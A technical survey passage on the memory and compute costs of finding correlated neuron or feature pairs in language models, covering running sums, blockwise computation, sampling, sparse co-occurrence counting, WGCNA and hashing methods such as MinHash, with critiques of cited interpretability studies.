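Memory usually runs out before computing time does. A 421 GB table doesn't fit on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, but it fits on a server with eight such GPUs.

The next step in the analysis may need even more memory. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups, usually starts from the complete table. With the 8-byte numbers common in such software, the table for Llama grows to 842 GB, and the program has to update it after each of 458,751 merges. Each merge depends on the one before, so a GPU can't run them in parallel as it does matrix multiplication. Partial correlations also need a lot of memory. Inverting the covariance matrix for the whole model takes on the order of 10¹⁷ operations, far fewer than computing the matrix, but the full matrix takes up 1.7 TB in 8-byte numbers.

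Even when the table fits, the next step can be hard. *Neuralink* (2024) describes a system for running language models on smartphones, which stores neurons that fire together next to each other. If we treat neurons that often fire together as close, the ideal order is the shortest path that visits every neuron once. Nobody knows an efficient way to find this path for large numbers of neurons, so the system links pairs one at a time, starting with the most correlated.

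Other analyses never need the whole table at once. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a large square matrix computed from an autoencoder's weights, but needs only a weighted sum of its entries. A program can compute the matrix one block at a time, add each block's contribution to the sum, and then discard the block.

Whether researchers can compare every pair therefore depends on the number of units, the hardware and what they want to do with the scores. Claims that it is infeasible often omit these conditions. For example, *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) calls direct comparison impractical for a layer of 2,048 neurons and two million samples, which it estimates would take 8 × 10¹² operations and 512 MB. The GPU assumed above could do this in about a tenth of a second, and the data would fit in an ordinary laptop's memory.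 The paper's argument for compressing the recordings is much stronger for a whole model.

### Running sums

The recording is often larger than the table of pairs. At 2 bytes per value, the activations of all of Llama's neurons on ten million tokens take up 9.2 TB, 22 times as much as the table. Fortunately, there is no need to keep them, because we can write the correlation as

*r* = (Σ*xy* − Σ*x*Σ*y*/*T*) / √((Σ*x*² − (Σ*x*)²/*T*) × (Σ*y*² − (Σ*y*)²/*T*))

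and update the five sums as each input arrives. Four of them describe a single unit, and only Σ*xy* needs an entry for each pair.

For example, in the table of five short prompts, neuron A has activations of 2.1 and 1.7 on the two prompts that end in "an", neuron B has 0.9 and 1.2, and both are zero on the rest. The sums are Σ*x* = 3.8, Σ*y* = 2.1, Σ*x*² = 7.30, Σ*y*² = 2.25 and Σ*xy* = 3.93, which give a correlation of 2.334 / √(4.412 × 1.368), or 0.95. A sixth prompt would add one term to each sum, and we could then delete its activations.

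This method is sensitive to rounding because it subtracts large numbers that may be almost equal. For example, a unit with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an average square of 10,000.01, and subtracting the squared average of 10,000 leaves a variance of 0.01. Neighbouring 4-byte numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding the average square can by itself change the variance by several percent, and millions of additions introduce further errors. One remedy is to subtract a rough average from each unit's activations at the start. Another is to use 8-byte numbers for the sums, as *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) does. That study compares each autoencoder feature only with itself, before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. It therefore needs 16,384 correlations for Gemma 2 2B, while comparing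 all pairs would need 268 million. At this size 8-byte numbers take almost no extra memory, but for the whole of Llama they would double the table of pairs to 842 GB.

### An exhaustive search across GPT-2 models

Gurnee and colleagues used running sums to search for matching neurons. Taking one neuron from each of two medium-sized GPT-2 models gives 9.7 billion possible pairs. Symmetry doesn't reduce the work, because the table's rows and columns belong to different models. The table takes up 39 GB, and filling it from 100 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Comparing one model with four others, and repeating each comparison for the random baseline, takes roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or almost two days on the GPU assumed above.

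They justify the running sums by saying that the activations of two models would take up 36 petabytes. This looks like a unit error, because at 2 bytes per value the total is 39 terabytes, or 36 tebibytes. That is still inconvenient to store, but it is about a thousand times less than they state.

An exhaustive search shows where each neuron's best match is and whether any strong match exists. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron with the neurons in every layer of the other models and found that the best match tends to sit at a similar depth. If they had searched only the corresponding layer to save time, they would have had to assume this. When a neuron has no strong match, they can also conclude that no single neuron in the other model behaves similarly on this text, whereas a partial search might have missed it. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons exceeded the random baseline by more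 than 0.5, compared with just over 1% in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia-160M, another small model.

Using smaller models and less text quickly reduces the computation required. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* uses GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 neurons, and 5 million tokens of text. Comparing two models then takes about 140 times fewer operations than in the earlier study, which makes it practical to repeat the search at three points during training.

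### Working in blocks

If the table doesn't fit in memory, we can compute it one block at a time. Llama's 458,752 neurons divide into seven groups of 65,536. Comparing two groups produces a block of 4.3 billion sums, which takes up 17 GB. There are 28 blocks, 21 for pairs of different groups and 7 for groups compared with themselves.

A block is only complete after the last input, so each new set of blocks needs all the activations again, and we have to either store them or rerun the model. An 80 GB GPU has room for three blocks next to the model's weights, which means ten passes over the text. For ten million tokens, the ten passes take 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and the multiplications 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the job would take about 11 hours on one GPU. Rerunning the model is a sensible way to save storage here, but a poor choice if each column comes from a separate prompt of 100 tokens, because every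 pass then takes 100 times as much computation.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder, 2026) uses blocks to compare autoencoder features from two small language models, Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m. It counts how often each of 12,288 Mamba features fired on the same token as each of 32,768 Pythia features, over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. The paper describes the direct calculation as too large for a GPU with 24 GB. The finished table takes up only 1.6 GB, but the on/off recordings take up about 450 GB at one byte per value. The program therefore loaded the tokens from disk in batches and processed 512 Pythia features at a time.

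They stored the on/off values in bfloat16, a 2-byte format, but kept the running counts in 4-byte numbers. Correct counts require the larger format because bfloat16 can represent every whole number only up to 256, and a count that grows by one at a time would get stuck there. The 4-byte format is exact for whole numbers up to about 16.8 million, which is enough for 10 million tokens.

A conclusion drawn from exact counts can still be weak. Nagaraj and colleagues found that nearly every Mamba feature had a Jaccard similarity above 0.35 with some Pythia feature, and they take this as evidence that the two models learn largely the same features. But no best match scored above 0.41, and they did not compute the similarity expected by chance. For units that are on half the time, that is 0.33, as noted for pair B.

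### Keeping only the strongest neighbours

Most pairs in the table are of no interest, so a program can compute it block by block and keep only the highest scores for each unit. Storing 100 neighbours for each of Llama's neurons, with 8 bytes for each neighbour's index and score, takes 0.37 GB instead of 421 GB. The multiplication takes as much computation as before, and the saved scores are still exact.

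*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses such lists to compare two autoencoders trained on the same activations. It lists the features in the second autoencoder that correlate most strongly with each feature in the first, then checks whether features that are correlated in the first have matches in the same part of the second. Short lists are also easier to read. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, attach each component's strongest neighbours to a description that people can search with ordinary questions. Their largest example has 512 components and about 131,000 pairs, so the full lists would have fit in memory.

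The choice of score matters even more once the other pairs have been discarded. *LLM in a flash* (2023) reports an attempt to speed up a language model by storing each neuron together with its "closest friend", the neuron that most often fires with it. Closest friends fired together at least 95% of the time, but a few very active neurons were the closest friends of almost all the others, so the system kept loading the same neurons. A score that accounts for firing rates, such as phi or the *z*-score, reduces this problem.

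Keeping a fixed number of neighbours also ignores how many partners each neuron has. With a list of 100, a neuron with no real partners still gets 100 neighbours, and a neuron with 500 partners loses 400 of them. Adding a minimum score solves the first problem but not the second. In a large group, neuron A may also list neuron B without B listing A, so before building a graph, researchers have to decide whether to link two neurons when only one lists the other.

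### Correlation graphs of single texts

The studies so far combined all their text into one table. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a separate table for each of about 10,000 texts per model. Each table covers one layer and contains the Pearson correlation between every two residual-stream dimensions, which the paper calls neurons, over the text's 256 to 1,024 tokens. The paper treats each table as a graph, with dimensions as nodes and correlations as links.

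They tested whether the graph shows how well the model predicts the text, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually follow. They trained simple predictors, called probes, on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. Some probes received the correlations and others the activations. The table gives the *R*² of the better of two probes in each case, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

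| Model | *R*² from activations | *R*² from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Correlations also predicted facts about the subject of a text more accurately. For GPT-2, *R*² rose from 0.34 to 0.54 for the year of an artwork and from 0.57 to 0.65 for the location of a place.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the connections between units contain far more information about performance than the activations do. But their comparison favours the correlations. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions per layer, so a probe on activations receives 768 numbers, while one on correlations receives 589,824, nearly half of them duplicates. The correlations also summarise how the dimensions vary over the whole text, which average activations can't do. A fairer comparison would also give the activation probe the variance of each dimension.

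In their work, too, the step after computing the graph can become the bottleneck. They report 0.6 million links per graph for 768 dimensions and over 26 million for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B, but these figures count every pair twice, so there are 0.29 million and 13.1 million distinct pairs. Computing the larger graph from 1,024 tokens takes about as many operations as running the model on two tokens. But a probe with 26 million inputs and 32 hidden units has about 840 million weights, and the complete graphs for all 11,452 Qwen texts would take up 1.2 TB.

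For the larger models, they therefore removed weak links and switched to a graph neural network, a type of probe whose size grows with the number of dimensions instead of its square. In the smaller models, removing 90% of the links barely affected the predictions. With 1% left, *R*² was still above 0.6, higher than for the probes on activations. On models with up to 14 billion parameters, the sparse graphs reached an *R*² of up to 0.91. But a short text produces many accidental links. If 256 tokens were independent, the strongest of 13.1 million correlations between unrelated dimensions would be about 0.33.

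A graph of a single text shows only how units vary together within that text, so it usually misses links that appear only when a corpus mixes different kinds of text, such as the shared response to code described earlier. Rarely active units are also a problem, because a neuron that fires on one token in 2,900 will usually not fire at all in a text of 1,024 tokens. The method suits residual-stream dimensions, which nearly always have some nonzero value, much better than sparse neurons or features.

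Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs, dimensions with especially strong links to the rest of the graph. They averaged the graphs over all texts and picked the 50 strongest hubs. In both Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text. Part of this stability may come from including the first token in the correlations. A few residual-stream dimensions often take extreme values there, which inflates their correlations.

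To test whether hubs matter, they set 1% of the dimensions in a middle layer to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Removing random dimensions reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while removing the strongest hubs reduced it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. These drops are probably relative to the original score, since a model that started at 80% and lost 69.8 points would score below the 25% expected from guessing. In every model, removing the strongest hubs did more damage than removing the dimensions with the highest activations. Removing the least connected dimensions did much less damage. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost only 2.86% when they removed a tenth of them.

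The experiment is good evidence that hubs are important to the model, but it doesn't show that they are important because of their correlations. Setting a dimension to zero removes its contribution to every later layer as well as its correlations with other dimensions. If its usual value is far from zero, this also puts the model in a state it doesn't normally encounter. Replacing each hub with its average value would avoid most of this disturbance. Shuffling a hub's values among the tokens of a text would be a more direct test, since it would break the correlations without changing the range of values.

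## Sampling and counting only the pairs that occur

Comparing every pair of *n* units on *T* inputs takes 2*n*²*T* operations, so researchers can save work by using fewer inputs or units. If most activations are zero, researchers can also skip every product that contains a zero and count only the pairs that fire together.

### Using fewer inputs

Most correlations don't need ten million tokens. If two units have a true correlation of ρ and the inputs are independent, the correlation measured in a sample has a standard error of

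(1 − ρ²) / √*T*

a standard result that Afyouni, Smith and Nichols restate in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (2019). For weak correlations this is about 1/√*T*. The table applies it to all 105 billion pairs of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. The third column gives the strongest correlation we would expect by accident if no two neurons were related and their activations roughly followed a bell curve. It is about 6.7 standard errors.

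| Tokens | Standard error | Strongest accidental correlation | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.067 | 42 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.021 | 7 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 70 minutes |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 12 hours |

For frequently active neurons, 10,000 independent tokens are therefore enough to pick out almost every pair with a correlation above 0.1.

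However, tokens from the same document are not independent. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the 500 preceding tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector. Part of this is geometric, since 500 random vectors in a 2,000-dimensional space would account for 25%. But Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) also found dependence at the level of single features in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. After an autoencoder feature fires in Pythia-160M or Gemma 2 2B, the activation vectors of later tokens still lean towards that feature's direction. The effect fades faster in text spliced together from unrelated sentences, and how long it lasts varies widely between features.

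This persistence reduces the number of tokens that effectively count. In 1935 the statistician Bartlett proposed a correction for two unrelated series, which Afyouni and colleagues include in their review. If the activations of the two units on neighbouring tokens have correlations of *a* and *b*, and these fade at a constant rate with distance, then *T* tokens are worth only

*T* × (1 − *ab*) / (1 + *ab*)

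independent ones. With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, a million tokens are worth about 105,000, so the standard error is 0.003 instead of 0.001 and a *z*-score that ignores the problem is three times too high. If *a* is 0.9 but *b* is zero, nothing is lost. The right correction therefore differs from pair to pair, and dividing every score by the same number would be wrong for most of them.

Afyouni and colleagues used brain scans to show how misleading uncorrected scores can be. They correlated the activity of one brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in a different person, where any link must be accidental. A test with a 5% error rate should flag about six regions. The uncorrected test flagged 40, while their correction, which also allows for delayed links between the two series, flagged three.

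With language models, it is often easier to leave gaps between the recorded tokens. Comparing all pairs takes 26 times as much computation per token as running Llama, so recording only every 26th token roughly doubles the computation per column. In the example with correlations of 0.9, activations 26 tokens apart have a correlation of just 0.06. A million of these columns would take 2.3 hours on the GPU assumed above, while consecutive tokens would take almost 12 hours to reach the same precision. A document's topic can persist for much longer than 26 tokens, so it also helps to take a few tokens from each of many documents.

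### Rare units need chosen text

The standard error is a poor guide for units that rarely fire. If two units each fire on one token in 2,900, and fire together on a tenth of those tokens, their correlation is 0.1, which is ten times the standard error for 10,000 tokens. But in a sample of 10,000 tokens, each unit fires only three or four times, and in about 70% of samples the two never fire together. We would need around 145,000 tokens to expect five joint firings.

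A small sample also produces strong accidental correlations between units that rarely fire. If all of Llama's neurons fired independently at this rate, more than 100 million pairs would still fire together at least once in 10,000 tokens. A typical pair that fired together once would have a correlation of about 0.3, far above the table's 0.067, which assumes a bell curve.

Larger random samples help only gradually. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* builds co-activation networks from a million tokens of educational web text, with 16,384 transcoder features in each layer of two small Gemma 3 models. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens fires about 100 times in that sample. This is enough to detect another feature that fires with it half the time, but one that fires with it 1% of the time will probably do so once or not at all in the sample.

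Adding text in which the rare units are likely to fire is more efficient. Of the targeted prompts used by Shilov and colleagues, about 29,000 stop just where the text switches to another language, and 46,000 test the model on passages from famous texts that it may have memorised. The targeted prompts together make up less than 5% of the data, but researchers have to know in advance which behaviours they might otherwise miss.

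Deliberately adding text of one kind changes the firing rates and therefore the joint counts we should expect. To estimate the counts for ordinary text, we can weight each token by its kind of text's share of ordinary text divided by that kind's share of the sample. Suppose Welsh makes up 0.1% of ordinary text and 10% of the sample. Each Welsh token then counts as 0.01 and every other token as 1.11. For a pair that fires together only in Welsh, the weighted estimate uses 100 times as many joint firings as a random sample of the same size would contain, so its relative error is ten times smaller. We can also score the Welsh and non-Welsh text separately.

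### Using fewer units

Sampling units saves more work than sampling inputs, because the work is proportional to the number of inputs but to the square of the number of units. A random 10% of Llama's neurons has 1% of the pairs, so the table of scores shrinks from 421 GB to 4.2 GB. Scoring every pair in that sample on ten million tokens takes seven minutes.

Sampling neurons is almost useless for finding small groups. A 10% sample has a one-in-a-million chance (0.1⁶) of including all six neurons for "an", and an 11% chance of including at least two. A 50% sample would include all six one time in 64. Drawing many samples doesn't help. A hundred separate 10% samples take as much computation as the exhaustive comparison, yet they miss about 37% of all pairs because many pairs turn up more than once.

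Large groups are easier to find this way. A group of 100 neurons will usually have about ten members in the sample, and the chance of fewer than three is 0.2%. Researchers can then look for the rest by comparing the average activation of the members they found with the activation of each of the 459,000 neurons, which takes very little computation.

Random samples of neurons are most useful for estimating statistics about the whole network, such as the share of pairs with a correlation above 0.5. If one pair in a million is correlated that strongly, the 10% sample should contain about 1,000 such pairs. The estimate is less precise than one based on 1,000 independent observations, because many pairs share a neuron.

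Some network-wide statistics are biased in small samples, and averaging over more samples of the same size doesn't remove the bias. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a network's activity uses. It is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix. Random error makes the measured covariance of two unrelated units slightly positive or negative, and squaring makes both errors add to the denominator, which lowers the estimate. For 1,000 independent units of equal variance, the true ratio is 1,000, but 1,000 inputs give an estimate of about 500. Chun and colleagues derived a corrected estimator and report that its results for a language model did not depend on the sample size.

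Comparisons between two networks have a similar problem. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) analyses how errors from sampling neurons and inputs combine when researchers measure the similarity of two systems. It assumes that the neurons are a random sample, which is easy to draw from an artificial network but, as the paper concedes, may be impossible to get from a brain.

Researchers can also choose units by what they respond to. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, wanted to map the features that a Gemma model uses for biology. They started from autoencoders with about 65,000 features each and compared how active the features were on a biology textbook and on textbooks about world history and geology. They shortlisted features that were well represented in the biology text, more typical of it than of the other two,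 or concentrated in particular chapters. They then reviewed example sentences for each shortlisted feature and paired only those that passed. They filtered partly to improve quality, because many of the most active features track punctuation or formatting and would otherwise fill the graph.

Winnicki and colleagues report that the graph recovers the structure of the textbook's chapters, but some of this agreement comes from the filter, which used concentration in a chapter as one criterion for including a feature. The filter also removes a biology feature's links to general grammar features before the counting starts.

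### Counting only the pairs that occur

On most inputs, nearly all sparse units are inactive, and a product with a zero adds nothing to the joint count. So we can skip the zeros and still get exactly the same counts as the matrix product. We store the counts in a hash table, which has entries only for pairs that have occurred and finds any entry in roughly one step.

1. For each input, list the active units, or the *k* units with the highest scores in each layer.
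2. Add 1 to the individual count of each unit on the list.
3. Add 1 to the table entry of each pair on the list, and create the entry if it doesn't exist yet.
4. After the last input, delete pairs below a minimum count and score the rest from *c*₁₂, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *T*.

If the list for one prompt contains units 3, 8 and 21, the third step updates the entries for (3, 8), (3, 21) and (8, 21). For correlations of raw activations, each table entry holds the running sum Σ*xy* instead of a count.

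An input with *m* active units takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 updates, one for each pair. Shilov and colleagues keep five neurons in each of 30 layers, so each prompt gives 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs. Ten million prompts then take 1.1 × 10¹¹ updates, compared with 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations for the matrix product over the same 30 layers.

That is a factor of 33 million, but the gain in time is much smaller. GPUs multiply matrices very quickly, while each update to a large hash table has to wait for access to a different place in memory. If one processor core makes 20 million updates per second, it finishes the counting in an hour and a half. The matrix product takes ten hours on the GPU assumed above. Several cores can share the counting. With either method, running the model on ten million prompts of 100 tokens takes longer, about 44 hours on the same GPU, excluding the time to compute any attribution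 scores.

For learned features, the time needed to count pairs depends on how many features are active. With 100 active features per token there are 4,950 pairs, whether the autoencoder has 16,000 features or a million. Counting them over ten million tokens takes 5 × 10¹⁰ updates, or about 40 minutes on one core. The matrix product for a million features would take 56 GPU hours. For small autoencoders, the matrix product can be the better choice. Luo and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features, of which about 20 are active on each token. Counting the 190 pairs per token takes about a minute and a half for ten million tokens, while the matrix product takes about a minute.

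The number of pairs to count grows with the square of the length of the lists. Winnicki and colleagues count two features as occurring together if both are present in the same sentence, and they note that one sentence can activate thousands of features. A sentence with 2,000 active features has about 2 million pairs. If that sentence has 20 tokens with 100 active features each, counting by token would take only 99,000 updates. Filtering the features first makes it practical to count over whole sentences.

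Memory can be a bigger problem than time. In Shilov and colleagues' setting, if every neuron were equally likely to make the top five, independently of the neurons in other layers, two neurons in different layers would appear together 1.2 times on average over ten million prompts. The prompts would produce about 65 billion different pairs, half of them seen exactly once. At 16 bytes per entry, the hash table would take up 1 TB, nearly three times as much as a plain table of every pair in the 30 layers. In a real model, some neurons make the top five far more often than others, which reduces the number of different pairs. Sparse autoencoders should also produce fewer pairs, because Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most of their latents are independent and only a small fraction form clusters that fire together more than chance predicts. But pairs that occur together by chance still occupy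 memory until the program deletes them.

One remedy is to delete pairs with a count of 1 after every million prompts, but this can remove real links between rare units. A pair that fires together once in each million prompts would have ten joint firings after ten million, but the program would delete it every time. It is safer to count single units first and drop those that fire fewer times than the minimum joint count, since a pair can't fire together more often than its rarer member fires.

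With top-*k* lists, it is simple to avoid the hash table. The lists for all ten million prompts take up only 3 GB, because an index within a layer fits in 2 bytes, so a program can read them repeatedly. Each time, it counts only the pairs between two particular layers in an ordinary table of 0.8 GB, saves the pairs that pass the thresholds, and clears the table for the next of the 465 combinations of layers. The number of updates stays the same, no real pair is lost, and the program never needs more than a few gigabytes.

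### What a top-*k* cut leaves out

A strict limit on neurons per layer excludes neurons that fire weakly but consistently with others. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 ranks first in its layer on 1,000 prompts, and a neuron in layer 12 ranks sixth in its layer on exactly the same prompts. The two may be almost perfectly correlated, but with a limit of five neurons per layer their joint count is zero. Raising the limit to ten would include the pair, but there would be four times as many pairs to count, or 44,850 per prompt.

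This matters in practice for the 28 neurons that perform addition in layer 18 of Llama. Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons by their average attribution score on 256 addition prompts, and only 17 of the 28 were among the top 40. The other 11 probably reach the top five on few addition prompts, if any, though some may do so for certain numbers because their activations are periodic.

A search can find groups larger than the limit allows on any one prompt, because different members can appear on the list for different prompts. For example, Shilov and colleagues found a group that supports multiplication and has 42 neurons in four layers, although the list for each prompt can include at most 20 neurons from four layers.

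The competition for places within a layer also makes the usual formula for expected counts, *c*₁*c*₂/*T*, slightly too high for two neurons in the same layer. If the five places went to neurons at random, such a pair would appear together 0.97 times on average in ten million prompts, but the formula gives 1.22. The formula is right for neurons in different layers, so a score based on it slightly favours links between layers.

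A fixed activation threshold avoids this competition and includes every clearly active unit. The lists then vary in length, and a few inputs that activate many units can account for most of the updates. An input with 1,500 active units takes about 100 times as many updates as one with 150.

### Comparing only within blocks

Sparse counting helps little with units that are nearly always active, such as residual-stream dimensions, or with raw neuron activations that are rarely exactly zero. Biologists have the same difficulty when they study which genes are active together, because every gene has some level of activity in every sample. *“Blockwise” network analysis of large data* (Langfelder, 2018) mentions a biological data set with nearly 500,000 measurement points, about as many as Llama has neurons, and estimates that a full analysis would need some 7 TB of memory.

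The method he describes is part of WGCNA, a widely used program for gene networks (Langfelder and Horvath, 2008). It first divides the genes into blocks with roughly similar activity, using a variant of *k*-means clustering, which assigns each gene to the nearest of a set of centres. It then computes correlations only within each block and uses hierarchical clustering to find groups of genes, called modules. For each module it computes an "eigengene", a weighted average of the activity of the module's genes. Finally, it merges modules whose eigengenes are highly correlated, even if they come from different blocks.

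Unlike the exact block-by-block computation described earlier, WGCNA skips the comparisons between blocks and assumes that the correlations there are negligible.

With ten equal blocks, the largest table has a hundredth of the entries. For Llama's neurons it would take up 4.2 GB, and the correlations would take a tenth of the computation, or 70 minutes instead of 12 hours on ten million tokens. WGCNA saves more computation because it also measures how many neighbours each pair of genes shares, which takes on the order of *n*³ operations for *n* genes. In Langfelder and Horvath's example, splitting 50,000 genes into blocks of 7,000 cuts both the memory and this calculation by a factor of about 50. The initial clustering adds much less work than a full comparison. With WGCNA's default rule, Llama's neurons would need 1,000 centres, so each round would compare each neuron with those centres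 instead of 459,000 other neurons.

Langfelder says the approximation is often very good, but warns that the modules differ somewhat from those of a full analysis. He recommends using a single block where possible, and otherwise the largest blocks that fit in memory. The default limit is still 5,000 genes per block, mainly to keep older analyses reproducible.

The later steps repair some of the damage. According to WGCNA's manual page *Automatic network construction and module detection*, the program moves a gene to another module if the gene is clearly more correlated with that module's eigengene. By default, it also merges modules whose eigengenes have a correlation of about 0.85 or more. Both steps require the program to have already found a module. If a large group is split between two blocks, each half can form a module and the program can merge them, but the halves of a six-neuron group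 may be too small to detect. WGCNA's default minimum module size is 20 genes, so researchers looking for small groups of neurons would have to lower it even without blocks.

Using layers as blocks and comparing neurons only within each layer takes 3% of the work, but it would skip all 15 pairs among the six neurons for "an", which are in different layers. Blocks based on similar activity are more likely to keep such a group together. They still place each neuron in only one block, which is a poor fit for a polysemantic neuron with partners in several groups.

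To check how much a division into blocks misses, researchers can draw 1,000 neurons at random, compare each with every neuron in the model, and measure the share of strong links that cross a block boundary. For ten million tokens, this takes about a minute and a half on the GPU assumed above.

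## Hashing and sketching to find strong pairs without a full search

A search within fixed blocks misses every strong pair whose units are in different blocks. Hashing divides the units into blocks at random many times, so each strong pair has many chances to share a block. Sketching includes every pair, but many pairs share each stored sum. Both methods can miss strong pairs, but we can calculate how often.

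Computer scientists developed most of these methods for web pages, DNA sequences and random test data, and interpretability researchers seem to have rarely used them. Shilov and colleagues count joint appearances directly. Gurnee and colleagues compare every pair, as do Nagaraj and colleagues. Kutomanov's proposal to compress a layer's recordings is a step towards these methods. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B below are therefore estimates of the computing resources a search would need.

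### Random-hyperplane hashing

Locality-sensitive hashing, which Indyk and Motwani introduced in 1998, puts similar items in the same bucket more often than dissimilar ones. One version uses correlation as the measure of similarity.

1. Subtract each unit's average activation from its row of the activation matrix. The row is now a vector with one entry per input, and the correlation of two units is the cosine of the angle θ between their vectors.
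2. Draw a random number *g*ₜ from a bell curve for each input, and compute Σ*g*ₜ*x*ₜ for every unit. Give the unit the bit 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is not.
3. Repeat this with new random numbers until each unit has, say, 16 bits. Use these as its key, and compare only units with the same key.
4. Build more tables in the same way, so that a pair that missed each other in one table can meet in another.

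The random numbers in step 2 define a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space in half, and the bit records which side a vector is on. The hyperplane separates two vectors at angle θ with probability θ/π, so they share a bit with probability 1 − θ/π. Uncorrelated vectors are at 90°, so they share each bit with probability one half. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, which gives a probability of two thirds.

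With 65,536 possible keys, Llama's 459,000 neurons average about seven per key, and each hash table leaves 1.6 million of the 105 billion pairs to check. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 agree on all 16 bits only 8% of the time. The table below gives the number of hash tables needed for a 95% chance of finding a pair, and the number of unrelated pairs we would have to check, including repeats.

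| Correlation | Chance of sharing a bit | Tables needed | Unrelated pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.856 | 35 | 56 million |
| 0.7 | 0.747 | 319 | 510 million |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 1,967 | 3.2 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.564 | 28,500 | 46 billion |
| 0.057 | 0.518 | 111,000 | 178 billion |

To find pairs with a correlation of 0.9, this method needs 560 bits per neuron. Computing them for ten million tokens takes 51 seconds on the GPU assumed above, compared with 12 hours for all pairs. Each bit comes from a sum over inputs, so a program can update the sums token by token without storing the full recording. It can then check the candidate pairs on a stored sample of 100,000 tokens.

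The last row of the table is pair A from the earlier example, which is clearly linked, with a *z*-score of 57. But its two units agree on a bit with probability 0.518, barely more often than unrelated units do, and the search would make more pair checks than there are pairs. Computing the bits alone would take almost four times as long as the exhaustive comparison.

Changing the key length doesn't solve this problem, which Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen (2015) call the "curse of weak outliers" in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations*. The time needed to hash *n* units and find pairs with a target correlation ρ grows roughly as *n*^(2 − *c*ρ), where *c* is a constant, so it is nearly *n*² when ρ is small. *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (2018) notes that many applications need to detect these weak correlations.

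Hashing is therefore a way to find near-duplicates. It would suit a search for the same feature in two autoencoders, or for redundant neurons that respond almost identically. It would miss most pairs that fire together on some inputs but not on others.

### MinHash for on/off data

Andrei Broder developed MinHash in the 1990s to find near-duplicate web pages. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two units. We put all inputs in a random order and record, for each unit, the first input that activates it. The two records match exactly when the first input to activate at least one of the units activates both. Each input that activates at least one unit is equally likely to come first, so the probability of a match is the Jaccard similarity *s*.

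In the table of five prompts, neuron A is active on two prompts and neuron C on all five. Their Jaccard similarity is 2/5, so their records match in 40% of random orders. In practice, a hash function replaces the random order by giving each input a pseudo-random number, and each neuron's record is the lowest number among the inputs that activate it.

With 100 random orders, each unit has 100 records. We divide them into *b* bands of *r* rows and compare two units if they agree on every row of at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability *s*^*r* and on at least one band with probability

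1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

With 20 bands of 5 rows, the probability that a pair matches in at least one band is 0.9996 at a similarity of 0.8, 0.47 at 0.5, and 0.006 at 0.2. More rows per band make the search stricter, and more bands make it more lenient.

Pair A has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.034, so this search would find it about one time in a million. With 100 bands of one row, the chance rises to 97%, but half of all unrelated pairs with the same firing rates would also pass. A better compromise is 2,500 bands of two rows, which finds pair A 95% of the time and passes 11% of the unrelated pairs. However, each unit then needs 5,000 records.

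Dense units cause the opposite problem, because they have a high Jaccard similarity even when they are independent. If two independent units are each active half the time, the search with 20 bands of 5 rows flags them 8% of the time. Hyperplane hashing avoids this because it subtracts each unit's average activation first.

MinHash takes fewer updates than exact sparse counting only if more than about 200 units are active at once. For an input with *m* active units, MinHash with 100 records per unit takes 100*m* updates, while counting the pairs exactly takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2. The prompts of Shilov and colleagues have 150 active units, so MinHash takes 15,000 updates and the exact count takes 11,175. For a sentence with 2,000 active features, MinHash takes a tenth as many updates as the exact count. MinHash always needs little memory, about 180 MB for all of Llama's neurons.

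### Random projection

Random projection keeps the full value of each random sum, whereas hyperplane hashing keeps only its sign. For each of *c* projections, we give every input a random sign, +1 or −1, and add up a unit's activations with those signs. This shrinks the unit's row of ten million activations to *c* numbers. We then estimate the correlation between two units from the products of their shortened rows. *Compressed Matrix Multiplication* (Pagh, 2011) cites a result by Sarlós that the error is on the order of 1/√*c* for rows scaled to length one.

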